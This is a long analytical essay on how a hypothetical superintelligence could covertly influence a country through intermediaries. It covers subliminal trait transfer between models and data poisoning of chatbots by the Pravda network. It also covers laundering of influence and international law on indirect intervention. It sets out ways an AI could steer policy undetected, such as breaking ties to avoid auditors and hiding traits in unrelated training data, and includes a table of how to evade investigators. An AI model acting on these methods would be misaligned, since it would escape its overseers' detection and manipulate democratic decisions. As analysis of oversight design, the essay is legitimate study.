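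All these figures measure adoption, so they don't test the committees' claim that a firm that adopts a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. Testing that would mean giving the same decisions to models of different origin and comparing the results. Uren finds the section on risk "a bit handwavy", because its warning that ordinary tests may miss hidden problems applies to any AI system, whoever made it. He also notes that DoorDash treats its models' output as untrusted and puts several layers of checks around the models. The committees' two Republican chairmen also have a policy reason to press the claim, since they want public support for American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work.

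Firms can also stop using an AI model they have relied on. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, although it had built its own coding model on one. Replacing a model is quick compared with replacing telecoms equipment. A congressional committee warned about the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove their hardware from American networks. But Cursor has a possible alternative because its new owner, SpaceX, develops AI models. A firm in H that wanted to stop using S might find no substitute nearly as good, and would have to compete with rivals that still used S.

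A downloaded model is safer than S in one respect. It carries whatever its makers put into it during training and can't respond to later events, so its makers couldn't use copies already in circulation to influence a vote nobody had foreseen. S sells a live service, so it could adjust its advice to F on the morning of the debate.

Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could eventually lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through ordinary adoption of AI, even if no AI system is hostile and no sudden leap in ability occurs. Economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. As AI systems take over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and any firm or state that holds back loses ground to its competitors.

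On this account, H could lose control of its laws through thousands of purchases, none of which matters much by itself. If each of 1,000 firms using S's products moved support for the land law by 0.02 percentage points, the total would be 20 points, but an auditor checking one firm at a time would detect nothing.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Kasirzadeh, points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because the process would hurt many people while they could still vote, strike and boycott. A parliament might ban S's products in the fourth year if the country's farmers lost their livelihoods in the third. Kulveit and colleagues do not regard the outcome as inevitable either, and they call for regulation and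 international coordination to prevent it. The American episode gives some support to both views, since Congress and at least one large company did react, but only after the models were already in wide use.

### Models that learn from other models

A can come to resemble S without contacting it. Developers often train one model on another's output, a method called *distillation*, because it copies abilities cheaply. The House committees cite federal investigations that found Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of leading American models. American companies then built products on Chinese models. Some behaviors of an American model may therefore have passed into Chinese models and then into American products, without any dealings between the American model's developer and the companies that built those products.

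In those cases the copied text has some connection to the copied ability. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it, and called the effect *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a second model, the student, on what remains. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat, although the lists never mentioned animals.

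The original effect depended on a shared *base model*, the general-purpose model from which developers make specialised versions. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base model, but not from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues had a theoretical explanation for this. If two models start from the same internal numbers, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to make it more like the other in general. H could take some comfort from this, because A would be safe as long as it came from a different family than S.

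*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since weakened that assurance. The researchers ran thousands of trials on small models whose starting weights, training data, size and design they could vary separately. A student counted as a success only if it showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every student in a comparison group whose teacher had no such preference.

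| Teacher and student | Trials that succeeded | Median rise in preference in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting numbers, data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo models) | 14% | 2.5 points |

These results, all from the Pythia family except the last row, show that a shared base model makes the effect far stronger but isn't necessary. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). A trait corresponds to a pattern in a model's internal activity, and the part of the pattern that shows up in unrelated data is largely specific to that model, so another model picks up less of it.

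Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of a popular training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. They found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and that it depended heavily on context. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none, compared with 9% before any training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect when training a whole model, though a small one. On either account, S could not count on having the same effect on every system that learned from its output.

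Most of this work studies harmless preferences for animals. Dubiński and colleagues tried harder cases within a single base model. Students trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the model before training. Students also partly picked up a habit that their teacher showed only in response to a particular cue. The researchers chose these tests as stand-ins for more worrying traits, such as a hidden loyalty to a person or government, which they did not test.

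A hidden leaning towards opening H's land would belong in that category. S might supply A's developers with arithmetic exercises, and G's officials could inspect every one without finding any mention of land. Filtering the exercises by subject would be useless, because data on an unrelated subject can carry the trait.

### Helping to build the next model

S could influence A without writing any of A's training material. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write all the text, while the teacher only scored each word by how likely it would have been to choose it. A preference for bears still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and here students learned no more consistently from a teacher built on their own base model than from one built on another. Excluding animal names from the scoring reduced the effect sharply in some tests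 and almost eliminated it in one.

Developers increasingly use this kind of marking to finish training their models, so it is a plausible route for S. Neither a promise by S never to write training data for A nor a rule against selling S's output would close it. But a highly capable model may not be a highly effective teacher. In these experiments, a model with 160 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, and acquired little from any of them. Nobody has tested a superintelligent teacher, or one that chose its marks to pass something on.

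S's influence can also travel through its own replacement. If S helps to write the code, choose the data and mark the answers for a model called S2, then S2 may share many of S's preferences without having promised H anything. Unless the commitment binds S's successors, S2 is another third party, and S could retire without breaking its commitment while S2 carried S's influence into H's domain. A trait would normally fade over several generations. If each new model kept 58% of the previous one's tendency, 7% would remain after five. But the trait need not fade if each model shapes its successor on purpose, because each could restore what had been lost.

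### Agents acting through people's accounts

Many people now let AI agents read their email, manage their calendars and send messages for them. A farmer in H might ask such an agent to "help with the farm's debts", and the agent might write to his member of parliament in favour of the land law. The letter would come from his address, and he did authorise the agent to act. If the agent is S, this looks like the direct contact that even the weakest commitment forbids, although parliament would see only the farmer's name. If the agent is A and it took the idea from S, the influence has passed through both an AI system and a voter.

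Rushby's model of a computer assumed that each action belongs to exactly one party. The farmer's letter doesn't fit that assumption neatly, because the farmer gave permission and the agent supplied the argument. A commitment would have to specify whose action the letter was before anyone could apply a deletion test. One workable rule would count a message as the agent's unless the user had decided its content.

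*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 to consider such systems. They concluded that one instruction can set off a long series of smaller tasks, which the agent may pass to other agents and outside services, and that each step makes it harder to work out who was responsible for what. A supervisor may see only the final result, while another company holds the records of an important earlier step. These conclusions rest on expert judgement rather than measurement, but they fit the way developers assemble these systems from a model, a memory, search tools and add-ons that different parties maintain.

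Fuller records would help H trace a letter back to S, but they would also show what every farmer in the country had said to his assistant. H might reasonably decide not to keep them, even if it then can't tell which letters came from S. Jenkins and colleagues treat this conflict between traceability and privacy as unsolved.

### Ordinary people

People relay influence whenever they repeat something they have heard. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that, in February 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that over half the population used AI in some countries. A's advice could therefore reach a member of H's parliament through her hairdresser, brother and dentist, even if she has never used A.

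The clearest sign of this so far is in vocabulary. In 2024 Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", had become more common in recorded human speech after its release. Their first sample was academic talks, where speakers may read out text that a chatbot has polished, so their later evidence from conversational podcasts matters more. People who say "delve" in unscripted conversation have presumably picked up the word, either from a chatbot or from someone else who had picked it up.

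People pick up words more easily than opinions, because a new word asks them to give up nothing and nobody argues against it. A farmer in H who hears that outsiders should be able to buy land, by contrast, has his own interests to consider and neighbours who disagree. Rising use of a word after a certain date is also weaker evidence than an experiment, since words come into fashion for many reasons. Still, the finding suggests that a list of AI users would be a poor guide to who in H has come under A's influence.

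### Aims, side effects and drift

A commitment could treat all these routes alike, or distinguish them by what S intended or expected. *Intended relay* occurs when S acts on a third party to change H, as the United States apparently did with aid to Council members. *Foreseen relay* occurs when S acts for some other reason but expects H to change as a result. *Diffusion* is influence that spreads without anybody intending or expecting it, as in the spread of "delve".

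The same case can fit more than one description. The House committees call China's release of open-weight models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. CNAS distinguishes the Chinese state's direct use of AI systems from the dependence that grows as cheap models spread. A developer in Hangzhou may want foreign customers to depend on a model without knowing that it also nudges an American bank towards certain loans. The same model would then cause both intended dependence and an unintended effect on the bank's lending, which counts as diffusion.

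For a human adviser, foreseen relay covers little, because hardly anybody can predict what a neighbouring parliament will do after a change in food prices. S might predict it well, in which case much of what would be diffusion from a human economist would be foreseen relay from S. A commitment that banned foreseen relay would then grow stricter as S became more capable, until S could hardly advise K on anything. S could also avoid foreseeing an effect by not working it out, so the commitment would have to cover effects that S could easily have predicted.

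Banning only intended relay would leave S free to advise K, but H would have to judge S's motives. A natural test is whether S would have given K the same advice if nothing K did could affect H. S can pass a casual version of this test by steering H only when K's best options are equally good. Suppose that ten times a year S finds two recommendations that are equally good for K, and always picks the one more likely to bring H closer to the land law. K loses nothing, and an expert who reviewed any single recommendation would agree that there was no better one.

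Only the whole series would reveal what S was doing. If S were choosing between equal options at random, all ten choices would favour the land law about once in 1,024 years. An auditor could look for such a run if K handed over the recommendations S rejected as well as those it made, and if someone other than S could tell which were really equal. S would be harder to catch if it broke only one tie a year in favour of the law and left the rest to chance.

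## Laundering: when the intermediary hides where the influence came from

When S breaks a tie in favour of the land law, K's ministers can truthfully tell H that they chose the policy because it suited K, without mentioning S. *Laundering* means using an intermediary to hide where an influence came from or who is responsible for it. H could miss only one of these. It might know that S advised K and still blame only K, or it might be ready to blame S but not know that S was involved.

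### The department chair and her committee

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) starts with the example of a department chair who wants to abolish phlogiston studies. She has the authority to cut the courses herself, but she doesn't want to face the phlogiston scholars afterwards. So she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the subject gone. When the scholars complain, she replies that it was the committee's decision.

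On their definition, somebody launders her agency when all of the following hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. She ensures that another person, body or process helps to cause what happens there.
3. She presents this intermediary, openly or by implication, as having qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This hides how much of the outcome she caused.
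5. As a result, she fails to account properly for events in her area.

The fifth condition rests on the view that being responsible for something means being open to other people's demands for your reasons. The chair's colleagues can't demand her reasons, because she seems only to have appointed a committee. Rubel et al. think she wrongs her colleagues even if phlogiston studies deserved to go.

Now suppose S persuades K's ministers to demand the land law, and K's ambassador presents the demand as K's own idea.

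Under the first condition, S must answer for its own conduct towards H, because it made a promise about that conduct. It has no authority over H's laws, unlike the chair, who runs her curriculum. Rubel and colleagues count general duties, such as bargaining in good faith, alongside the duties of an office, so a promise fits easily. S also differs from the chair in that she could have abolished the courses openly, whereas S could not have lobbied H's parliament without breaking its word. In this respect, S is more like a criminal who hides cash by mixing it with the takings of an honest business. If S made a direct-only commitment, it could argue that it owes H no account of its dealings with K. The first condition would then hold only if S has some wider duty not to mislead.

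The second condition holds if K acts because of S's persuasion. But "ensures" is a strong word, so a stray remark that K's ministers overheard would not satisfy it.

The third condition fits least well, because S never speaks to H and so never vouches for K directly. But a party can also vouch for something by using it. Rubel and colleagues argue that when Houston's school district fired teachers based on a secret formula, it implied that the formula was fit for the purpose. S might advise K to announce the demand as the result of a cabinet review, which would imply that K had reached its own conclusion. Even if S doesn't do this, it benefits from the usual assumption that a government speaks for itself, though it is debatable whether that counts as S presenting K as independent.

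The last two conditions depend on what H can find out. If parliament asks K for its reasons, hears about K's farming companies and never thinks of questioning S, both hold. Both would fail if S had told H in advance what it was advising K to do, and why. Requiring S to disclose its advice and reasons would therefore make laundering harder, while still letting S advise anyone it liked.

### If S is not a moral agent

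All this assumes that S can be responsible for what it does. Rubel and colleagues note that we may be impressed by an autopilot that steers a ship through a storm, but it would be odd to respect or resent it. Whether a superintelligence would be more like the autopilot or a human captain is an open question, and its intelligence alone doesn't settle it.

If S is like the autopilot, it has no duties and owes nobody an explanation, so the first and fifth conditions no longer apply. The second and fourth still apply because they concern causes and what H can see. A weaker version of the third also applies, because S's output can lead people to think that K is independent whether or not S means anything by it. The remaining conditions define laundering by origin alone. Influence is laundered if H would have recognised it as S's had it arrived directly, but fails to recognise it because it came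 through K. An investigator can use this definition without a theory of machine morality.

Responsibility then falls on people, and S takes the committee's role. In 2017 ProPublica reporters found that Facebook's automated advertising system offered them an anti-Semitic category of users and suggested more categories to enlarge the audience. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer at the time, replied that the company had "never intended or anticipated" this use. Rubel and colleagues accept that she was probably telling the truth but still call it laundering, because Facebook had chosen to run the system with very little human supervision. S's developers could give the same answer about the land law.

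They might add that nobody could have predicted what S would do. Some philosophers believe that learning machines create *responsibility gaps*, which are harms that no human had enough control over to be responsible for. Rubel and colleagues take no side on whether such gaps exist, but point out that claiming one is a way to launder. Rubel and colleagues would ask what the developers could reasonably have found out. If the developers had never tested how S's advice to one country affected its neighbours, their claim to a gap would be weak.

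### Four things that look like laundering

Much relayed influence hides nothing, or nothing that anybody needed to reveal.

| | What happens | Why it is not laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Open relay | K announces that it wants the law because S recommended it | H can see S's part |
| Ordinary delegation | S leaves a decision to K because it is K's to make | Leaving it to K is all S has to explain |
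| Endorsed persuasion | K tests S's argument, adopts it and credits S | K can give its own reasons, and H knows where to ask for S's |
| Coincidence of interests | K wanted the law before S mentioned it | S's advice made no difference |

Whether S has kept its promise doesn't depend on which of these labels applies. Open relay breaks a named-channel commitment just as secret relay does, because the commitment is about the route the influence takes.

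Delegation is the hardest to tell apart from laundering. Rubel and colleagues imagine another chair who also wants phlogiston studies gone and knows a committee would vote against it, because hardly anybody in the department likes the subject. She appoints one because she believes that departments should govern themselves. Her actions, her knowledge and the result are much the same as in the original story, but she is not laundering, because the reason she gives for appointing the committee is her real one.

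Knowing the verdict in advance is therefore not enough to make a consultation laundering. This matters because S could probably predict the verdict of almost anybody it consulted. A better test is whether S would have left the matter to K if it had expected K to refuse. The democratic chair would still have appointed her committee if she had expected it to refuse, while the original chair would have found some other way to get the result.

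Rubel and colleagues discuss a Wisconsin case that is useful for thinking about persuasion. A judge sentencing Eric Loomis mentioned a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, but also gave his own reasons, based on Loomis's conduct. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the score had not been decisive, and told judges to support any use of such scores with independent factors. This kept responsibility with the judge. But Rubel and colleagues concede that he may have thought of his reasons after seeing the score. K's ministers could likewise honestly give their own reasons for following S's advice, and afterwards find it hard to say whether the reasons or the advice came first.

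### Hard cases

S can launder a demand through K even if K sincerely agrees with it. The chair's committee was sincere too, and she picked its members for that reason. K's sincerity helps hide S's influence, because K's ministers will answer hostile questions truthfully and at length. K's agreement makes K responsible for the demand, but S still has to explain its own part.

F may not know that its adviser is S. For example, a consultancy might sell F advice under its own brand but get all of it from S. F could then sincerely tell H that it has never dealt with S. Questioning F harder wouldn't help H, because the origin was hidden before the advice reached F. Who is laundering depends on who arranged the anonymity. If S asked for it, all five conditions probably hold. If the consultancy hid its supplier to protect its profits, S may only have failed to notice. That would be a weak excuse,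 because Rubel and colleagues hold agents responsible for what they could reasonably have found out as well as for what they knew, and S could find out a great deal about its customers.

The AI system A might have come to favour the land law because its developers trained it on millions of S's published answers. Nobody can see the origin any longer, and because of subliminal learning, even a careful search of the training data might not reveal it. The influence is laundering if S worded those answers with A's developers in mind, but diffusion if S wrote them for its own users, since it then didn't ensure anything about A. The text could be identical in both cases, so H's best chance of telling them apart would be to compare what S writes in public with what it writes where no developer can collect it.

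In the last case, S gives money only to people who already agree with it, so each gift looks innocent on its own. Suppose H has ten groups campaigning for the land law and ten against, each with a budget of 100,000. A foundation that S finances gives each group in favour another 300,000. Nobody has changed an opinion, and every recipient has old leaflets to prove it. But the supporters' share of all campaign spending has risen from 50% to 80%. Coincidence of interests explains the groups' opinions, but not how often voters hear them. S's influence is open if the foundation publishes its donors. If it conceals them, S has done almost exactly what the chair did, finding people who already held the desired view and giving them the means to act on it.

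### How much blame an intermediary absorbs

Economists have measured what people gain by acting through someone else. Most of their experiments build on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another who has no say.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which players either decided repeatedly how much to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Players could bring this about by hiring an agent who shared little, without telling the agent to do so.

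Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, studied how onlookers punish someone who acts through an intermediary. The first player could split $10 with a poorer player, or sell the right to split it to an intermediary, who had no choice about buying. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings. All 64 participants played every role. When the first player kept the $10, the average punishment was $5.22. When she sold that right for $10, the intermediary had to keep the whole sum to cover the price, so the poorer player again got nothing, but the average punishment fell by about 18%, to $4.30.

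The effect did not clearly appear in a variant where the first player could let the intermediary take the money. The average punishment was $4.08 without an intermediary and $3.67 with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Coffman suggests that taking may outrage people more than keeping does, but another test that involved taking, with 24 participants, did find that using an intermediary reduced punishment at the highest profit.

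Much more of the blame shifts to the intermediary when the intermediary has a real choice. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four: a dictator, a delegate and two receivers. Each group had 20 points, to be split either fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and delegate and 1 for each receiver. The dictator could choose the split or leave the choice to the delegate. One of the receivers could then pay a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

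| How the unfair split came about | Average taken from the dictator | Average taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator handed over the choice, and the delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The same, but the dictator had no power to choose it himself | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The dictator left it to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Dictators understood this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. When other groups played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers did not become harsher towards dictators who delegated.

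Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility, which predicted punishment better than measures based on the outcome or on the players' intentions. It asks how much each player's move raised the probability of the bad result:

responsibility of a player = increase caused by that player's move ÷ sum of all the players' increases.

In the main version, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split, and 40% of delegates chose it when they had the chance. Delegating the choice therefore hardly changed the odds of an unfair split, and a receiver who had guessed these figures correctly would assign the dictator about 2% of the responsibility. Receivers directed a quarter of the punishment at him, so they seem to have held him somewhat more responsible than the formula implies.

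The measure gives a different answer for a superintelligence. Suppose people in H think the land law has a 10% chance of passing. S persuades K, which raises the chance to 70%, and K's demand then raises it to 100%. S bears 60/90, or two thirds, of the responsibility. If S could predict K perfectly and knew that K would succeed, S's move would account for the entire rise. But people who never learn about S see only that the chance jumps from 10% to 100% when K makes its demand, and they blame K for all of it.

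The punishers in these blame experiments knew about the delegation, along with everything else that had happened, and the dictators still escaped most of the punishment. *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, a related study, found that delegating shifts blame even when it removes any possibility of a fair outcome. Exposing the origin of an influence therefore doesn't by itself put the blame back where it belongs. If H discovered S's part in K's demand, H's voters might still be angry mainly with K.

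These results come from students playing for a few francs, so they are limited evidence of how a country would assign blame. A country that lost its farmland would have more time to think about who was responsible, and it might have older reasons to resent K. People also shifted less blame onto the die than onto a person, so S might escape less blame by working through A than through K, at least if H's voters regarded A as a mere device.

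### Asking for a result without asking for the method

A principal can also hide behind the vagueness of an instruction. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten private die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. Among those who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

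| How people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The study had 597 participants. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. Turning a dial towards "profit" lets someone cheat without explicitly stating the lie.

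In later studies, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The machines carried out about 60% in a tax-declaration game and 95% in the dice game. They were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all several generations old, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current systems behave. The finding that people ask for more cheating when they can ask vaguely is less likely to be outdated.

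S may not share the human wish to feel honest, but a vague request would still protect it from investigators. It could ask A to make H's farmers as prosperous as possible and leave A to work out that they could borrow more if outsiders could buy their land. The request itself would not mention the law. S might not even need a request. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports, and people preferred dishonest agents, especially when the agents were machines. Choosing the right agent took the place of instructing it, much as it did when S's foundation chose its campaigners. But Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, so A's logs could be better evidence than the memories of K's ministers.

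### The Pravda network and the chatbots

*Information laundering* does the same with a claim, passing it through a series of outlets until readers no longer connect it with its source. A well-known recent example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites based in Moscow. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites look independent but copy their material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people read its sites. The German broadcaster DW reported that some of them get around 1,000 visitors a month, compared with more than 14.4 million visits for the state channel RT.

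That makes sense if the intended readers are machines. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Human editors can be intermediaries too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's sites, which may let material from sanctioned outlets back in under another name. It also found that ChatGPT and Gemini used Pravda content without mentioning the network's Russian links, even when sources in the same answers documented those links.

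Researchers dispute how well the method works. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published that October, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower rate. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The researchers attribute such references to *data voids*, subjects on which chatbots can find little credible material.

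Much of the gap between 33% and 5% may come from the choice of questions, since NewsGuard selected claims it already knew the network was spreading. Its figure also measures how often chatbots repeated those claims, which doesn't establish that they got them from the network, because the network copies from sources they might have found anyway. The 8% figure is better evidence of where chatbots got their claims, but it comes from a small study, and a chatbot can pick up a claim without linking to anything. When UTS (2025) retried two of NewsGuard's claims, ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checks. By then, fact-checkers had evidently published the coverage that had been missing.

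Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to manipulation, but a void is where a manipulator would want to publish. Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, argues on similar grounds that the two findings are compatible, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such voids. The October study does undermine the idea that volume alone is enough, so three million articles on subjects that the BBC also covers may achieve very little.

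H is a small country, and perhaps only two newspapers and a university department have written about its land law, so the subject is close to a data void. S might need only forty competent articles, published on the websites of think tanks that its clients finance, to supply most of what any chatbot would find about it. All of those articles could be accurate.

### What an investigator could look for

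International law has tests for when one party controls another, but applying them requires evidence. Each of the likely signs of control has an innocent explanation, and S could avoid leaving most of them.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How S could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| K changes its position soon after talking to S | K asked for advice because it was already having doubts | Start years earlier |
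| K's demand repeats S's phrases or arguments | Both drew on the same research, or K's staff used S to polish the text | Vary the wording |
| The demand costs K more than it gains | K's ministers miscalculated, or wanted votes at home | Choose a neighbour that gains from the law |
| S gives K money or services | K is an ordinary customer | Support only those who already agree |
| K's ministers cannot explain their reasons | Ministers often can't | Persuade them properly |
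| Several apparently independent groups speak up at once | They are reacting to the same news | Spread them over a year |
| Somebody has hidden contacts or deleted records | Trade secrets, or a tidy archivist | Rely on public advice that needs no hiding |

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common origin than shared phrases. If S's analysis overstates H's wheat harvest by 3.7% and the same error appears in K's demand and F's leaflets, a common origin is very likely. However, that origin might be an older report that S also copied, and S makes few mistakes to trace.

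No single sign should change anybody's mind very much. Suppose H's investigators think there is a 5% chance that S is behind K's demand, and they find a sign that would appear 80% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it weren't. The chance rises to

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

A second sign of equal strength would raise the probability to 46% and a third to 77% if the signs were independent, but they often wouldn't be. A government that buys services from S, for example, will also talk to it often and pick up its phrases, so those three signs together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

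Finding nothing is even harder to interpret. A clean record would be good evidence of innocence if the launderer were clumsy, but a careful S could read the same table as the investigators and leave a record about as clean as an innocent one. The signs would then mostly pick out careless intermediaries and honest ones with bad luck.

Someone could also plant traces of S's style. If the rival superintelligence T wanted H to stop trusting S, it could write K's talking points in that style, including an error S often makes, and let a journalist find the file. H would then blame S for influence that came from T.

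## What international law says about acting through others

Even if H's investigators proved that S was behind K's demand, they would still need a rule to determine what S owed H. International law has such rules because states often act through militias, companies and friendly governments and then deny responsibility. It covers indirect interference in more detail than any other body of law. States made these rules for one another, and S is not a state, but it helps to begin by imagining that it is.

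The law separates what a state has promised from *attribution*, which means treating a third party's act as the act of whoever is behind it. Under the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaks one of its obligations. H can therefore complain about K's demand in two ways. It can argue that the demand was S's act, or that S's own dealings with K broke a promise, regardless of whose act the demand was.

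### Nicaragua v. United States

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a revolutionary movement, took power in Nicaragua after the fall of President Anastasio Somoza. The United States at first gave the new government economic aid, but ended it in 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. It also began to fund the *contras*, an armed opposition that included former members of Somoza's National Guard. In 1983 Congress set aside money to support military operations in Nicaragua "directly or indirectly".

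In April 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction and withdrew when the Court disagreed, but the judges continued without it. Later courts have treated their judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), as the starting point for deciding how far a state is responsible for the actions of people it supports. The United States was in S's position, the contras in K's and Nicaragua in H's. American trainers and advisers mostly stayed across the border or in international waters while the contras entered Nicaragua.

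Nicaragua's most ambitious claim was that everything the contras did was an act of the United States, including the murders, kidnappings and torture it accused them of. Its evidence included sworn testimony from Edgar Chamorro, a former leader of the FDN, one of the two main contra groups. He said that the CIA had chosen or approved the group's leaders, and that it had told the FDN in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops, then told it the opposite in 1984. The Court accepted that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN.

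The court still rejected the claim. Nicaragua could have succeeded by showing that the contras depended so completely on the United States that they were in effect part of its government. A congressional committee had reported that the United States could control them only by stopping the aid. The judges said this gave it considerable *potential* control because the contras needed the aid so badly, but they wanted evidence that the United States had used that control. The contras also kept fighting after their military aid ended in October 1984, which counted against complete dependence. Similarly, K's reliance on S's advice would not be enough evidence unless H could show that S had exploited it.

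Nicaragua could also have succeeded by proving that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the crimes took place. Nicaragua pointed out that each contra offensive had followed a new grant of American money. The International Court of Justice replied that the timing of an offensive may depend on a donor's money even if the donor did not plan the offensive. Because the contras could have committed the crimes without American control, the Court held that the contras remained responsible for them.

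In early 1984, however, people paid and instructed by an American agency laid mines in Nicaraguan ports, and the Court treated the mining as an American act. It did the same with attacks on ports and oil installations that American agents had helped to plan, direct and support.

### A breach without attribution

The International Court of Justice then considered what the United States had done itself. Under customary law, the rules that bind states because they generally follow them and believe they must, states have a duty of *non-intervention*. It forbids them "to intervene directly or indirectly in internal or external affairs of other States". The court held that the United States had clearly breached this duty by giving the contras money, training, weapons, intelligence and supplies. Twelve judges voted for the finding and three against, according to the court's summary, *Case Concerning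 the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*.

So a promise can forbid S to use K even if nothing K does counts as S's act. H would have to prove what S did for K and why, but not that S ordered the ambassador's visit. H might not have to prove that K did anything wrong, either. The Court never decided whether the contras had committed the crimes Nicaragua alleged, because the American breach didn't depend on the answer.

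S and K could also want different things. The United States said it wanted only to change Nicaragua's policies, while the contras wanted to overthrow its government. The Court held that supporting the contras in order to coerce Nicaragua was intervention, even if American aims didn't go as far. By the same reasoning, S couldn't excuse itself by saying that it cared about efficient farming while K only wanted the land.

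The ban has a serious gap, however, because intervention is wrongful only if it uses coercion. It must also concern a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or its foreign policy, and H's land law is surely such a matter. But S's advice to K coerces nobody, and K's trade offer may not either. Nicaragua had complained that the United States stopped giving it aid, cut its sugar quota by 90% and finally banned all trade with it. The Court did not regard these measures as a breach of non-intervention, so a trade deal with a condition attached is unlikely to be a breach.

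However, the International Court of Justice found by the same majority that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation that the two countries had signed in 1956. S's promise to H could likewise forbid pressure or persuasion that customary law does not prohibit.

Humanitarian aid can be lawful whatever its recipients are fighting for. In 1985 Congress voted $27 million for the contras, to be spent only on humanitarian aid such as food, clothing and medicine. The International Court of Justice said that such aid is lawful only if it goes to everyone in need in Nicaragua, not merely to the contras and their dependants. On that model, S could offer free harvest forecasts to everyone in H, but could not offer them only to groups that campaign for the land law.

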